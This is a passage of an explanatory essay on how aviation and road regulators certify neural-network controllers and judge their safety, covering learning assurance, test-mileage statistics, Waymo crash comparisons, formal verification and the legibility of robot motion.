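5. She freezes the model, converts it for the aircraft's computer, and shows that the conversion has not changed its behaviour.
6. She records every step, so that an analyst can trace the finished model back to its data and training runs.

With a test every tenth of a tonne, 9 of the 101 results would be wrong, so learning assurance would have revealed the fault. It would have worked here because the spacing was fine enough, but a narrower fault could still fall between two tests. A camera image has millions of pixel values, so the developer can't space her examples evenly through all the possibilities and has to argue that they are representative.

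This approach replaces one kind of traceability with another. An analyst can trace a model to the data that produced it, which helps in looking for the cause of a fault, but still can't find out what any given weight is for.

EASA's restrictions suggest that it does not yet regard the new evidence as equal to the old. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will at first reject applications with trained components at level A or B, and accept only models trained offline on labelled examples. A developer can't claim a lower level by arguing that the network is a small part of a larger system.

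EASA also ranks AI systems on a separate scale, by how much they do without people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems cooperate with one, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. A controller that flies an aircraft by itself would be Level 3. According to a flight-school manager in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or above before 2035. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, says systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use if people cannot understand or trace their decisions. It wants humans to remain the only decision-makers.

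### The FAA looks at the finished model

The FAA's first approvals are for "learned" models, which are frozen after training. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, then show that the model in the aircraft meets them. Bezzecchi and colleagues list six such properties: precision, behaviour, expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data.

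A sensitivity requirement could have caught the fault in the altitude network. If the requirement allowed a change of a tenth of a tonne to alter the advice by no more than 50 feet, the 380-foot jump just above 64.5 tonnes would violate it. An analyst who audited only the training process might have found every step in order and approved the model. The FAA similarly worries that the standard industry is now drafting concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished product.

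One weakness of the FAA's list is that it counts whatever a model does inside its ODD as intended behaviour and uses "unintended" only for what it does outside. The 40,000 feet at 65 tonnes would therefore be an error in intended behaviour, and an average over the whole range could hide it. The average error over the 101 tests, one for every tenth of a tonne, is about 100 feet. Somebody must still require a limit on the worst error and find a way to measure that error.

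### The Collins cruise-level adviser

Collins Aerospace took its cruising-altitude adviser, Recommended Cruise Level, through this process. A conventional algorithm can do the same job but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Evans quotes Ford as saying that the purpose was to test the certification path, and that the capability was not new.

Collins used an issue paper, a document in which the FAA and an applicant settle a question that existing rules do not answer. It first submitted a white paper describing the network's design, intended use and ODD, where the training data came from, and how engineers had prepared the data and trained the model. The white paper also included test results on accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA then agreed which evidence would show compliance with the airworthiness rules, and recorded this in an approved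 issue paper that applies to several TSOs. Ford says Collins worked directly with the FAA for over a year.

The adviser's low criticality, level D, limited the possible harm and also changed what Collins had to prove. According to Cofer's slides, software at level D is a black box. The developer tests it against its requirements, and the standard contains very little about how it works inside and nothing about unintended functions. DO-178C has no objectives at this level for low-level requirements or structural coverage, so Collins did not need most of the links that break in a trained network.

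Engineers also had a conventional algorithm for the function, so they could presumably calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's. Many trained controllers can't be checked this way, because engineers have no such algorithm for tasks like recognising pedestrians.

The case is good evidence that an authority and an applicant can agree on a new kind of evidence before a new standard exists. It gives very little guidance on certifying a network that steers. Bezzecchi and colleagues say it shows that "novel ML algorithms can be certified under existing processes", which is true at level D, but Collins has an obvious interest in this route to certification succeeding.

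Cofer would also allow a simple network at any level, even A, if it has only a few numerical inputs with known limits and the developer can justify that it does nothing unintended. This seems right in principle. The altitude network's output is a straight line between one threshold and the next, so calculations at 60, 64.5, 65, 65.5 and 70 tonnes are enough to establish its behaviour across the whole range. Cofer accepts that complex networks, including those that process images, cannot yet meet this standard. EASA currently restricts networks by level alone, so it would exclude even a network of thirteen numbers at level B.

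### Rules still in draft

A common standard would spare each applicant from having to negotiate afresh what evidence to provide. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Its first issue covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, and only up to level C, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A supporting report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

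The first issue therefore does not cover a developer who trains a robot by trial and error, or lets it keep learning in use, even if the robot could do only minor harm.

EASA's rules are also unfinished. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal would initially limit how critical an AI system may be and prohibit learning during operation. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its next concept paper, which extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 systems. Such guidance lets developers start preparing evidence, but it does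 not lift the restrictions in the proposed rules.

EASA had worried that ED-324 would arrive too late to support rules the EU's AI Act requires. That pressure may have eased, because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (McGinley, 2026, *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*). In the meantime, EASA handles projects one at a time through special conditions based on its concept papers.

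The FAA's policy of working case by case also has drawbacks. It suits a regulator that is still learning what to ask for, but it gives the next applicant less to plan with. A bill before the US Congress would require the FAA to publish expected times for the steps towards a type certificate and a plan for improving the issue-paper process. The bill concerns new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, rather than AI. A Senate committee passed it on 22 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026).

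### Approving a system in stages

With all these methods, the authority decides whether to approve the system before it enters service. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* proposes making approval a continuing process. An approval would cover particular uses in particular contexts, and the people responsible would widen or narrow it as evidence came in.

Some of the evidence needed to approve an autonomous system can come only from operating it. Approving the system in stages would ease this problem and limit the harm while people collect the evidence. Suppose a new driverless shuttle has an unknown flaw that injures someone once in 10,000 hours on average. If an authority lets 1,000 shuttles run ten hours a day for ninety days, it should expect about 90 injuries, compared with about one if it lets only ten run.

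Regulators and companies already practice parts of dynamic certification. The FAA prefers to start with less critical functions and with experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. Driverless-taxi companies move from testing to paid service and from one district to the next. Neither is full dynamic certification, because nobody has to set out beforehand which results would justify the next step.

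The small fleet is also a poor way to find flaws. The ten shuttles have a 41% chance of injuring no one in their ninety days, and the authority might then approve the other 990 with the flaw still in place. Near misses would help reveal it if the company recorded and reported them. Even a clean record applies only to the conditions in which the shuttles ran. If the authority allows night driving after a good summer of daylight driving, it is still predicting how the shuttles will perform in conditions they have not driven in.

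Software updates cause a more awkward problem. If an approval carries over to each new version, the evidence behind it may describe a controller that is no longer in use. Waymo's record before August 2025 could not have shown what the cars would do at school buses after that month's update. But if every update cancels the evidence, a company that updates every few weeks never collects enough, and has a reason to delay fixes. Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi company Joby Aviation told Evans's panel that he hopes developers will be able to update trained models periodically without full recertification, though he thinks regulators and industry still have to define how. EASA's proposal would allow updates if the changes are documented, but leaves open how much of the old evidence remains valid.

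One can also object on behalf of peers. Unlike the crew of an experimental aircraft, who know they are taking part in a trial, a cyclist beside one of the ten shuttles has not agreed to anything and probably does not know which stage the shuttle has reached.

I still expect stages to be safer than a single decision on the same evidence, if the authority fixes in advance the rules for moving forward and can send a system back a stage. Suppose it allows the next stage after 2,000 hours without a serious incident, and an unsafe system has one every 1,000 hours on average. That system has about a 14% chance of passing on a single attempt. If the company may make a small change after each failure and restart the count, the system has about a 77% chance of passing within ten attempts, even if none of the changes makes it safer. The authority can prevent this by counting the failed attempts too,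 unless the company shows what caused each incident and that the change removed the cause.

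## How much testing and proof can establish

If the authority lengthened the 2,000-hour trial in the last example to 3,000 hours, the unsafe system's chance of passing on a single attempt would drop from 14% to 5%. The same calculation gives how much testing a claim about any failure rate needs, which for very rare failures is more than anyone can manage.

### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose a car fails at a constant rate of *F* per mile and its failures are independent. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *F*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*Fn*) when *F* is small. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below *F* chooses *n* so that a car with a rate of *F* would drive *n* miles without a failure only 5% of the time. That means e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05, so *n* = ln(20)/*F*, or about 3/*F*.

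The 95% confidence level means that a car that is too dangerous passes the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a car is safe once it has passed. That probability also depends on what proportion of the cars tested are too dangerous.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars, using American drivers' accident rates. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

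| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

These distances are minimums because they assume the event never happens. One death during the trial raises the required distance from 275 million miles to 435 million, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

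*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that mileage estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo used the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The warning is sound, but it doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's RAND study, which they calculated with the binomial distribution. They use the normal approximation where they expect more than 30 events, and it is fairly accurate there.

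Aviation allows a much lower failure rate. For large airliners, authorities generally accept a catastrophic failure only if it is expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying nonstop.

### Rates too low to measure

Two papers from 1993 argued that testing alone cannot establish failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA examined ways to avoid the long test that such a rate would require. One is to extrapolate from the decline in failures as developers correct faults, but this still takes an impractical amount of testing when the target is so low.

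An engineer can also run two separately written programs, so that both must fail before anything goes wrong. Suppose each program fails in one hour out of 100,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is well below the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that affects both programs, they fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit. To rule out such shared failures, the engineer would have to test the pair for about 300 million hours, and the second program was meant to avoid a test of that length.

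According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, an assessor who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give the system only about an even chance of surviving another 1,000. The assessor can reasonably expect it to run much longer only if there was already good reason to expect this before the test.

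Both arguments concern what an assessor can justifiably claim about such software, and neither shows that it is unsafe. They apply less strongly to road vehicles than to airliners. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, which is about 270 times the aviation limit. A large taxi fleet can eventually drive enough miles to test a claim about that rate, but it has to carry passengers and share the streets to do so.

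### Ways to need fewer miles

Engineers have three main replies to the argument, and the oldest is to use evidence from before the test. Suppose an assessor has studied a design and thinks it has a 90% chance of being sound and a 10% chance of having a hidden flaw. If the flaw would cause a failure every 10,000 hours, then 30,000 hours without one reduce the probability of the flaw from 10% to about half a percent. If it would cause a failure only once in a million hours, the same test reduces that probability only to 9.7%. Testing is therefore good at removing doubts about frequent failures, but nearly all the confidence about rare ones comes from whatever justified the original 90%. With conventional software, that is usually careful inspection of code that an analyst can trace to its requirements. A trained network can't be inspected in this way.

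Counting milder events shortens the test much more. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a discussion of the RAND report among safety engineers, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from killing anyone, whoever is driving. He estimated that a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that those miles must include the same conditions, at the same frequency, as the human driving in the comparison.

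Bishop's million miles also have to be free of crashes. By 2015, Google's test cars had been in 11 crashes over about 1.3 million miles, though seven were too minor to report to the authorities.

The larger assumption is that deaths will stay in proportion to crashes. American drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. If a driverless fleet had 80% fewer crashes but each was five times as likely to kill someone, it would kill people at the same rate as human drivers. This could happen if the cars avoided nearly all minor collisions but occasionally drove at full speed into something they had not detected. Seat belts and airbags make such crashes less likely to kill people inside cars, but they don't protect pedestrians. Counting serious injuries as well as crashes is a sensible way to check the assumption.

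Simulation can concentrate a test on the situations that matter. In a hypothetical case, a child runs into the road once every 100,000 miles, and a developer wants to show that her car hits fewer than one such child in a thousand. She would need to drive about 300 million miles to encounter 3,000 of these children, but she can simulate 3,000 encounters in an afternoon. The result applies to the road only if the simulated children move like real ones, the car's sensors respond to them as they would outdoors, and one in 100,000 miles is the right frequency. A simulator can give exactly repeatable results and still be wrong about all three.

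Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the cars would prevent many of the crashes people have, but it provides little evidence about crashes that only a driverless car would have, because the study reconstructed only crashes that human drivers had.

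### What an update does to the record

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same during the test and afterwards. Waymo's published totals for Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco area grew by about 92 million miles in the first half of 2026, or 3.5 million a week. If the company installed a new version every six weeks, each version would drive about 21 million miles. Even if no one died over that distance, the company could conclude only that the version's rate is below about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 13 times the human rate. A version would have to stay in service for a year and a half to reach 275 million miles.

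Miles driven before a software update can still count as evidence about the updated car, but only under assumptions that have to be justified. A developer might assume that the update changes the car's behaviour in only one kind of situation, so the evidence about other situations still holds. This can be reasonable when the update changes a separate, hand-written rule, but it is hard to defend when a network has been retrained, because correcting its response to a plastic bag can also change its response to a toddler.

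Waymo's August 2025 update made its cars worse at handling stopped school buses, so it isn't safe to assume that a new version is at least as good as the old one in every situation.

The 3/*F* calculation can also be applied to updates, counting each update as one test. If a company has installed 50 updates and none has made the cars more dangerous, the calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of its updates are harmful. That is a useful check on the company's process, but a fleet that gets nine updates a year could still receive a harmful one about every two years. The calculation also assumes that the company would have noticed any harmful updates, and that the next update is no more ambitious than the last 50.

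Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for the structured arguments that developers use to justify a system's safety, including one for change over time. The developer has to argue that each agreed change is adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed it correctly, and that the process for making changes is sound. The developer must also list "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. An analyst can then dispute the assumptions behind earlier test miles, though writing them down doesn't make them true.

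### What a large fleet has shown

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
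| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicle crashes on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo weights them towards the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that increase, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

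The estimate of the injury rate has become much more precise. When Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, made the comparison at 7.14 million miles, the rate was 0.41 per million miles. That corresponds to only three crashes, so the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 0.1 to 1.2. The latest figure corresponds to about 180 crashes, which narrows the range to 0.58 to 0.78.

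The company's totals include all the earlier miles, so a steady average is by itself weak evidence that recent software is as good. Subtracting the earlier totals from Waymo's figures through December 2025 gives about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for the following six months in the same four areas, slightly below the earlier 0.71. So the updates made in those months, taken together, do not seem to have raised the injury rate.

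*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison of crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers, made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Companies must report even minor contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read each crash description and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. This is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

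IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher. The overall rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, which is very close to Waymo's own figure.

Estimates of how often Waymo's cars crash in San Francisco, relative to other vehicles, depend heavily on the choice of crashes and comparison group. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes over a longer period. Waymo's weighting towards busy districts probably adds to the gap. Both comparisons favour Waymo's cars, but each percentage should be quoted with the type of crash it covers.

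There are several objections to the comparisons.

- **Roads:** Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out, and 22% of the crashes human drivers report to the police happen there. The results therefore can't be applied to freeway driving, which Waymo has since begun.
- **Empty cars:** A car without passengers has fewer people in it to injure. This makes the injury figures look somewhat better, but an airbag goes off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.
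- **Drivers and vehicles:** The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance study by Swiss Re, made with Waymo, weakens this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.
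- **Data:** IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish theirs, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also consider it unsustainable to keep reading every description by hand as fleets grow.

None of these seems large enough to reverse the result for injury crashes on city streets. The question is still open for deaths, and Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare fatal crashes alone. Its total is now close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died and the system has stayed the same throughout.

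### A known rate and an unforeseen stop

At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and 3.5 million miles a week, Waymo can expect two or three such crashes a week, and no more than six in almost every week. This forecast of weekly totals is good enough for most of what an insurer needs.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026. Other drivers caused most of them, often by hitting the Waymo from behind. According to the article, these findings are consistent with Waymo's safety claims. It also describes a few actions that hardly anyone could have expected.

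In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles went around it safely. After more than two minutes, a fifth collided with a pickup truck while trying to pass. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Arizona the following month, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for over eight minutes.

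Stopping after a collision is normally the right thing to do, and a car that can't continue has to stop somewhere. Each action probably followed from a reasonable general rule. But knowing the fleet's precise crash rate would not have helped anyone foresee either action.

Some unexpected actions don't affect the rate. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles as part of a crash. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes the US 101 crash, in which neither the SUV nor the pickup hit the Waymo. Passing a stopped school bus doesn't appear in crash statistics either, unless the car hits someone. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, says that such safety totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The totals are still the best evidence about injuries, but a regulator who looked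 only at them would have missed the school-bus fault.

### Proving a property of a network

Testing checks a system on some of its possible inputs. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues demonstrated this in *Reluplex* (2017) on networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice in a very large table, and trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network has 300 units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction it is in, the direction it is heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

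The units work like those in the altitude network. For any given combination of units that output zero, the rest of the network is simple arithmetic, which standard methods can search completely. The altitude network has four units and therefore at most 16 combinations, but 300 units have 2^300, or about 10^90. Reluplex avoids going through them all. It looks for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing some units to have outputs that don't fit their inputs, and corrects these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only when the corrections keep failing. If it shows that no violating input exists, the property is proved.

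One property was that a network never prefers "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, directions within about three degrees of straight ahead, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for one aircraft and 960 for the other. Reluplex proved it for 42 of the networks in about eight hours total. Proving another property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

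No amount of testing could have given the same certainty about those ranges. A proof that covered the altitude network's whole range of masses would have revealed the fault.

Verification programs now handle far larger networks. The benchmarks in the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition still included the ACAS Xu networks, but also VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the properties are usually much narrower. A typical property is that the network gives the same answer when the pixels of one particular picture change very slightly. A proof of this for a photograph of a pedestrian covers a huge number of nearly identical photographs, but not a photograph of the same pedestrian a step further on.

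### From the network to the vehicle

The ranges in the ACAS Xu proof show why proving a property of a network may establish little about safety. Two aircraft that start 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at a combined 1,940 feet per second meet in less than a second. If they are at the same height, the network's advice comes too late for either to turn away, so they could collide even though the proof is correct.

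To prove that two aircraft will not collide, an analyst would have to account for how quickly each one turns, what the other aircraft does, how accurate the sensors are, and how each piece of advice changes the situation in which the network gives the next one. ACAS Xu also switches between its 45 networks during an encounter, so a property that holds for each network separately may not hold when several are used in sequence.

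Some methods analyse the whole machine by calculating which states it can reach and checking whether any of them is unsafe. Elimelech and colleagues explain that this problem has no general solution and that the methods are limited to fairly simple systems or special conditions. The methods have been extended to some networks with few inputs. The result also depends on the equations that describe the machine, so a proof for a car on dry asphalt does not cover a car on ice.

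If a car's network reads camera images, proving that the car never hits a pedestrian would first require a definition of a pedestrian, which developers use training data to avoid writing. Verification therefore works best on small networks with a few measured inputs, which are also the easiest for engineers to test.

### Searching for a failure

When developers cannot prove that a system meets a requirement, they can use a simulator to search for a case in which it fails. This method, called falsification, needs only the controller's inputs and resulting behaviour.

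In an invented example, a developer requires the warehouse robot to stay at least 30 centimetres from the worker. Her search program first has the worker step out six metres ahead of the robot, which passes 90 centimetres away. At four metres the gap is 60 centimetres, and at three metres it is 40. Because the gap is shrinking, the program tries a still shorter distance, and at 2.5 metres the robot passes 25 centimetres from the worker, which breaks the requirement. The program has found a failure in four runs, while picking situations at random might have taken thousands.

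Many methods work roughly by scoring each run on how far it was from breaking the requirement, then looking for the lowest score. Elimelech and colleagues propose changing the surroundings a little at a time, such as by moving one obstacle, and recalculating only the part of the run that the change affects. The program builds up a branching set of variations until one fails. In tests on a simulated car with a neural-network controller that had to avoid obstacles, this worked better than the alternatives they tried.

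A failure found this way is solid evidence that the simulated system can fail, and the developer can study it and try to correct it. It does not show how often such a failure would happen in use, because the program searched specifically for failures.

Finding no failure is harder to interpret. If she draws 10,000 situations at random from the mix that the robot meets in use, and the robot passes them all, the 3/*F* calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 0.03% of such situations. If it passes 10,000 runs of a guided search, she has no such number. The guided search may be stronger evidence, since it is designed to make the robot fail, but its strength depends on how well it finds failures that exist. She can roughly estimate this by planting known faults in the robot's software and counting how many the search finds.

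Guided searches rely on failure approaching gradually, as with the shrinking gap, but a planner can switch to a completely different action when a cost crosses a threshold. If the robot keeps a wide distance right up to that point, the scores don't show that a failure is close. Elimelech and colleagues note that the searches' performance can also drop sharply when the requirement is complicated, and that failures are hard to find in a well-trained controller. A search can also change only what is in the simulator. A program that varies the traffic, the pedestrians and the light could run for years without finding that a car drives into floodwater, if none of its simulated roads can flood.

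## Why people and other machines misjudge what the system will do

A cyclist with a second or two to judge whether the driverless taxi beside her will pull over can't use a crash rate or a mathematical proof. Like most people, she is good at guessing what human drivers will do, but the way she guesses works less well for machines.

### Imagining oneself in the driver's place

People predict one another largely by imagining what they would do in the other person's position. Psychologists call this ability a theory of mind, which Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf describe in *Considering human/machine interactions* as extrapolating from one's own mental states to estimate how others might react. When a van slows beside a row of shops and its driver glances at the kerb, a cyclist can expect him to pull in without knowing how the van works, because she would do the same if she were about to stop.

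Surden and Williams argue that people cannot put themselves in the place of a machine whose workings are opaque to them, so those near an automated vehicle may find its movements harder to anticipate than a human driver's. The guidance by Bloomfield and colleagues cites their 2016 article, *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars*.

One reason is that the machine's senses differ from a person's. In one crash that Understanding AI reviewed, a Waymo stopped for the "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle" and another vehicle hit it from behind. There may have been no emergency vehicle. When a human driver stops for a siren, the driver behind can usually hear it too.

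A driverless car also does things that human drivers don't. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami wrote on Reddit that construction had led a Waymo to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. It stayed there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it. A driver coming up the ramp could not have expected this by imagining what she would do in the Waymo's place, because human drivers aren't confined to a permitted area.

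An autonomous car's objectives may also differ from a human driver's. An empty car on its way to a depot carries nobody who is late or embarrassed about holding up traffic, so it may wait much longer than a person would unless its developers penalized delay heavily enough in its cost function.

Imagining what a careful driver would do is still a good way to predict most ordinary driving. A Waymo stops at red lights and keeps to its lane, so a cyclist who expects it to drive carefully will usually be right. But people don't always expect a driver to do what they think he should. Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, call beliefs about what others will do empirical expectations, and beliefs about what others ought to do normative expectations. At a quiet stop sign, a driver may think the car ahead ought to stop completely but expect it to roll through, as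 most cars there do.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, made a similar distinction when Understanding AI asked him about a Waymo that another vehicle had hit in a "no stopping" zone. Whether it was lawful to stop there is a different question from whether a taxi would have stopped there. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, four of whom work at Waymo, define good driving mainly by normative expectations. That seems right, since a car that matched every empirical expectation would have to copy people's bad habits. But a car that drives just as people think it should can still surprise the driver behind.

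### Predictable motion and legible motion

Suppose a robot sets off across a warehouse towards one of two loading bays. Both are ten metres ahead, one a metre to the left of the robot's starting point and the other a metre to the right. If a worker knows that the robot is going to the right-hand bay, they only have to guess its path, but otherwise they have to infer the bay from how it moves.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion, which matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, from legible motion, which lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly. They showed that the two can require different movements. In their model, the observer expects the robot to move efficiently, much as people expect others to act sensibly.

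The predictability score is based on an observer who expects the path with the lowest cost. For a path ξ with cost C(ξ), the score is proportional to e^(−C(ξ)), so it falls as the cost rises.

For legibility, the observer has seen the robot go from its start S to a point Q and estimates the probability of each possible goal G:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × e^(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / e^(−V_G(S))

Here V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and P(G) is how likely the goal seemed at the start. A goal gains probability if the path so far would be a sensible beginning for a trip there. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal G* over the trip, with a weight f(t) that is larger for earlier moments:

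Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

In the warehouse example, suppose each metre counts as 5 units and both bays seem equally likely at first. Once the robot has moved two metres forward on the straight path to the right-hand bay, it has 8.04 metres left to that bay and 8.09 metres to the other. The difference of 0.05 metres comes to about 0.25 units. The right-hand bay is therefore e^0.25, or about 1.28, times as likely as the left. Its probability has risen only from 50% to 56%, so the worker has learned almost nothing about which bay the robot is heading for.

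| Path to the right-hand bay | Length | Predictability (straight path = 1) | Probability of the right-hand bay after two metres forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.05 m | 1 | 56% |
| One metre right in the first two metres, then straight ahead | 10.24 m | 0.39 | 77% |
| Two metres right in the first two metres, then back to the bay | 10.89 m | 0.015 | 92% |

Each swing to the right shows the goal earlier but takes the robot further from the path a worker who knew the goal would expect. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same conflict when a robot reaches for one of two adjacent targets. An early curve reveals the target but is less efficient than a straight line, which is ambiguous.

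Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that predictability and legibility can conflict. In a follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) limited how far the robot could depart from the expected path and tested the resulting motion on people new to the task. Legibility increased within the limit, but beyond it the motion confused observers, who grew less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

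The third path in the table suggests why. After two metres, the robot is further right than either bay, and a real worker might conclude that it is heading for a side door or has broken down. The formula gives the right-hand bay 92% only because it includes no goals other than the two bays.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) reports that later studies also found that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better and can make people feel safer and trust the robot more. Feeling safer is evidence of comfort, but someone can feel safe and still misjudge what the robot will do.

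The model expresses theory of mind as an equation and has the same weakness, which is that observers have to rely on their own idea of what is costly. If the robot swings a metre to the left to avoid a wet patch that only its sensors have detected, a worker who thinks only about distance will put the chance that it is going to the left-hand bay at 77%, although it is going to the other bay.

On a freeway, the path that scores best in a planner's calculations may keep the car in the middle of its lane until a gap opens, then take it across in one smooth movement. Drivers behind it get little warning except the indicator. Many people drift towards the line first, which makes the lane change somewhat less smooth but shows others what they are about to do. A planner that models how other drivers react can produce such signals without being programmed to.

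### What crashes from behind can show

If drivers often misjudged driverless cars, they should rear-end them more often than they rear-end other cars. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes, in which someone was injured or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
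| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Picking up or dropping off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars that a fast vehicle ran into | 1 |

This does not show that the Waymos surprised anyone. Half of them were stopped at a sign or light, where drivers expect stopped cars. Someone who hits a car there was probably following too closely or distracted. Surprise is more plausible in the 19 crashes where the Waymo was moving or yielding. The reviewer found a couple of possible cases of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for something that isn't there. In another crash, a Waymo in Phoenix may have braked suddenly for a dog.

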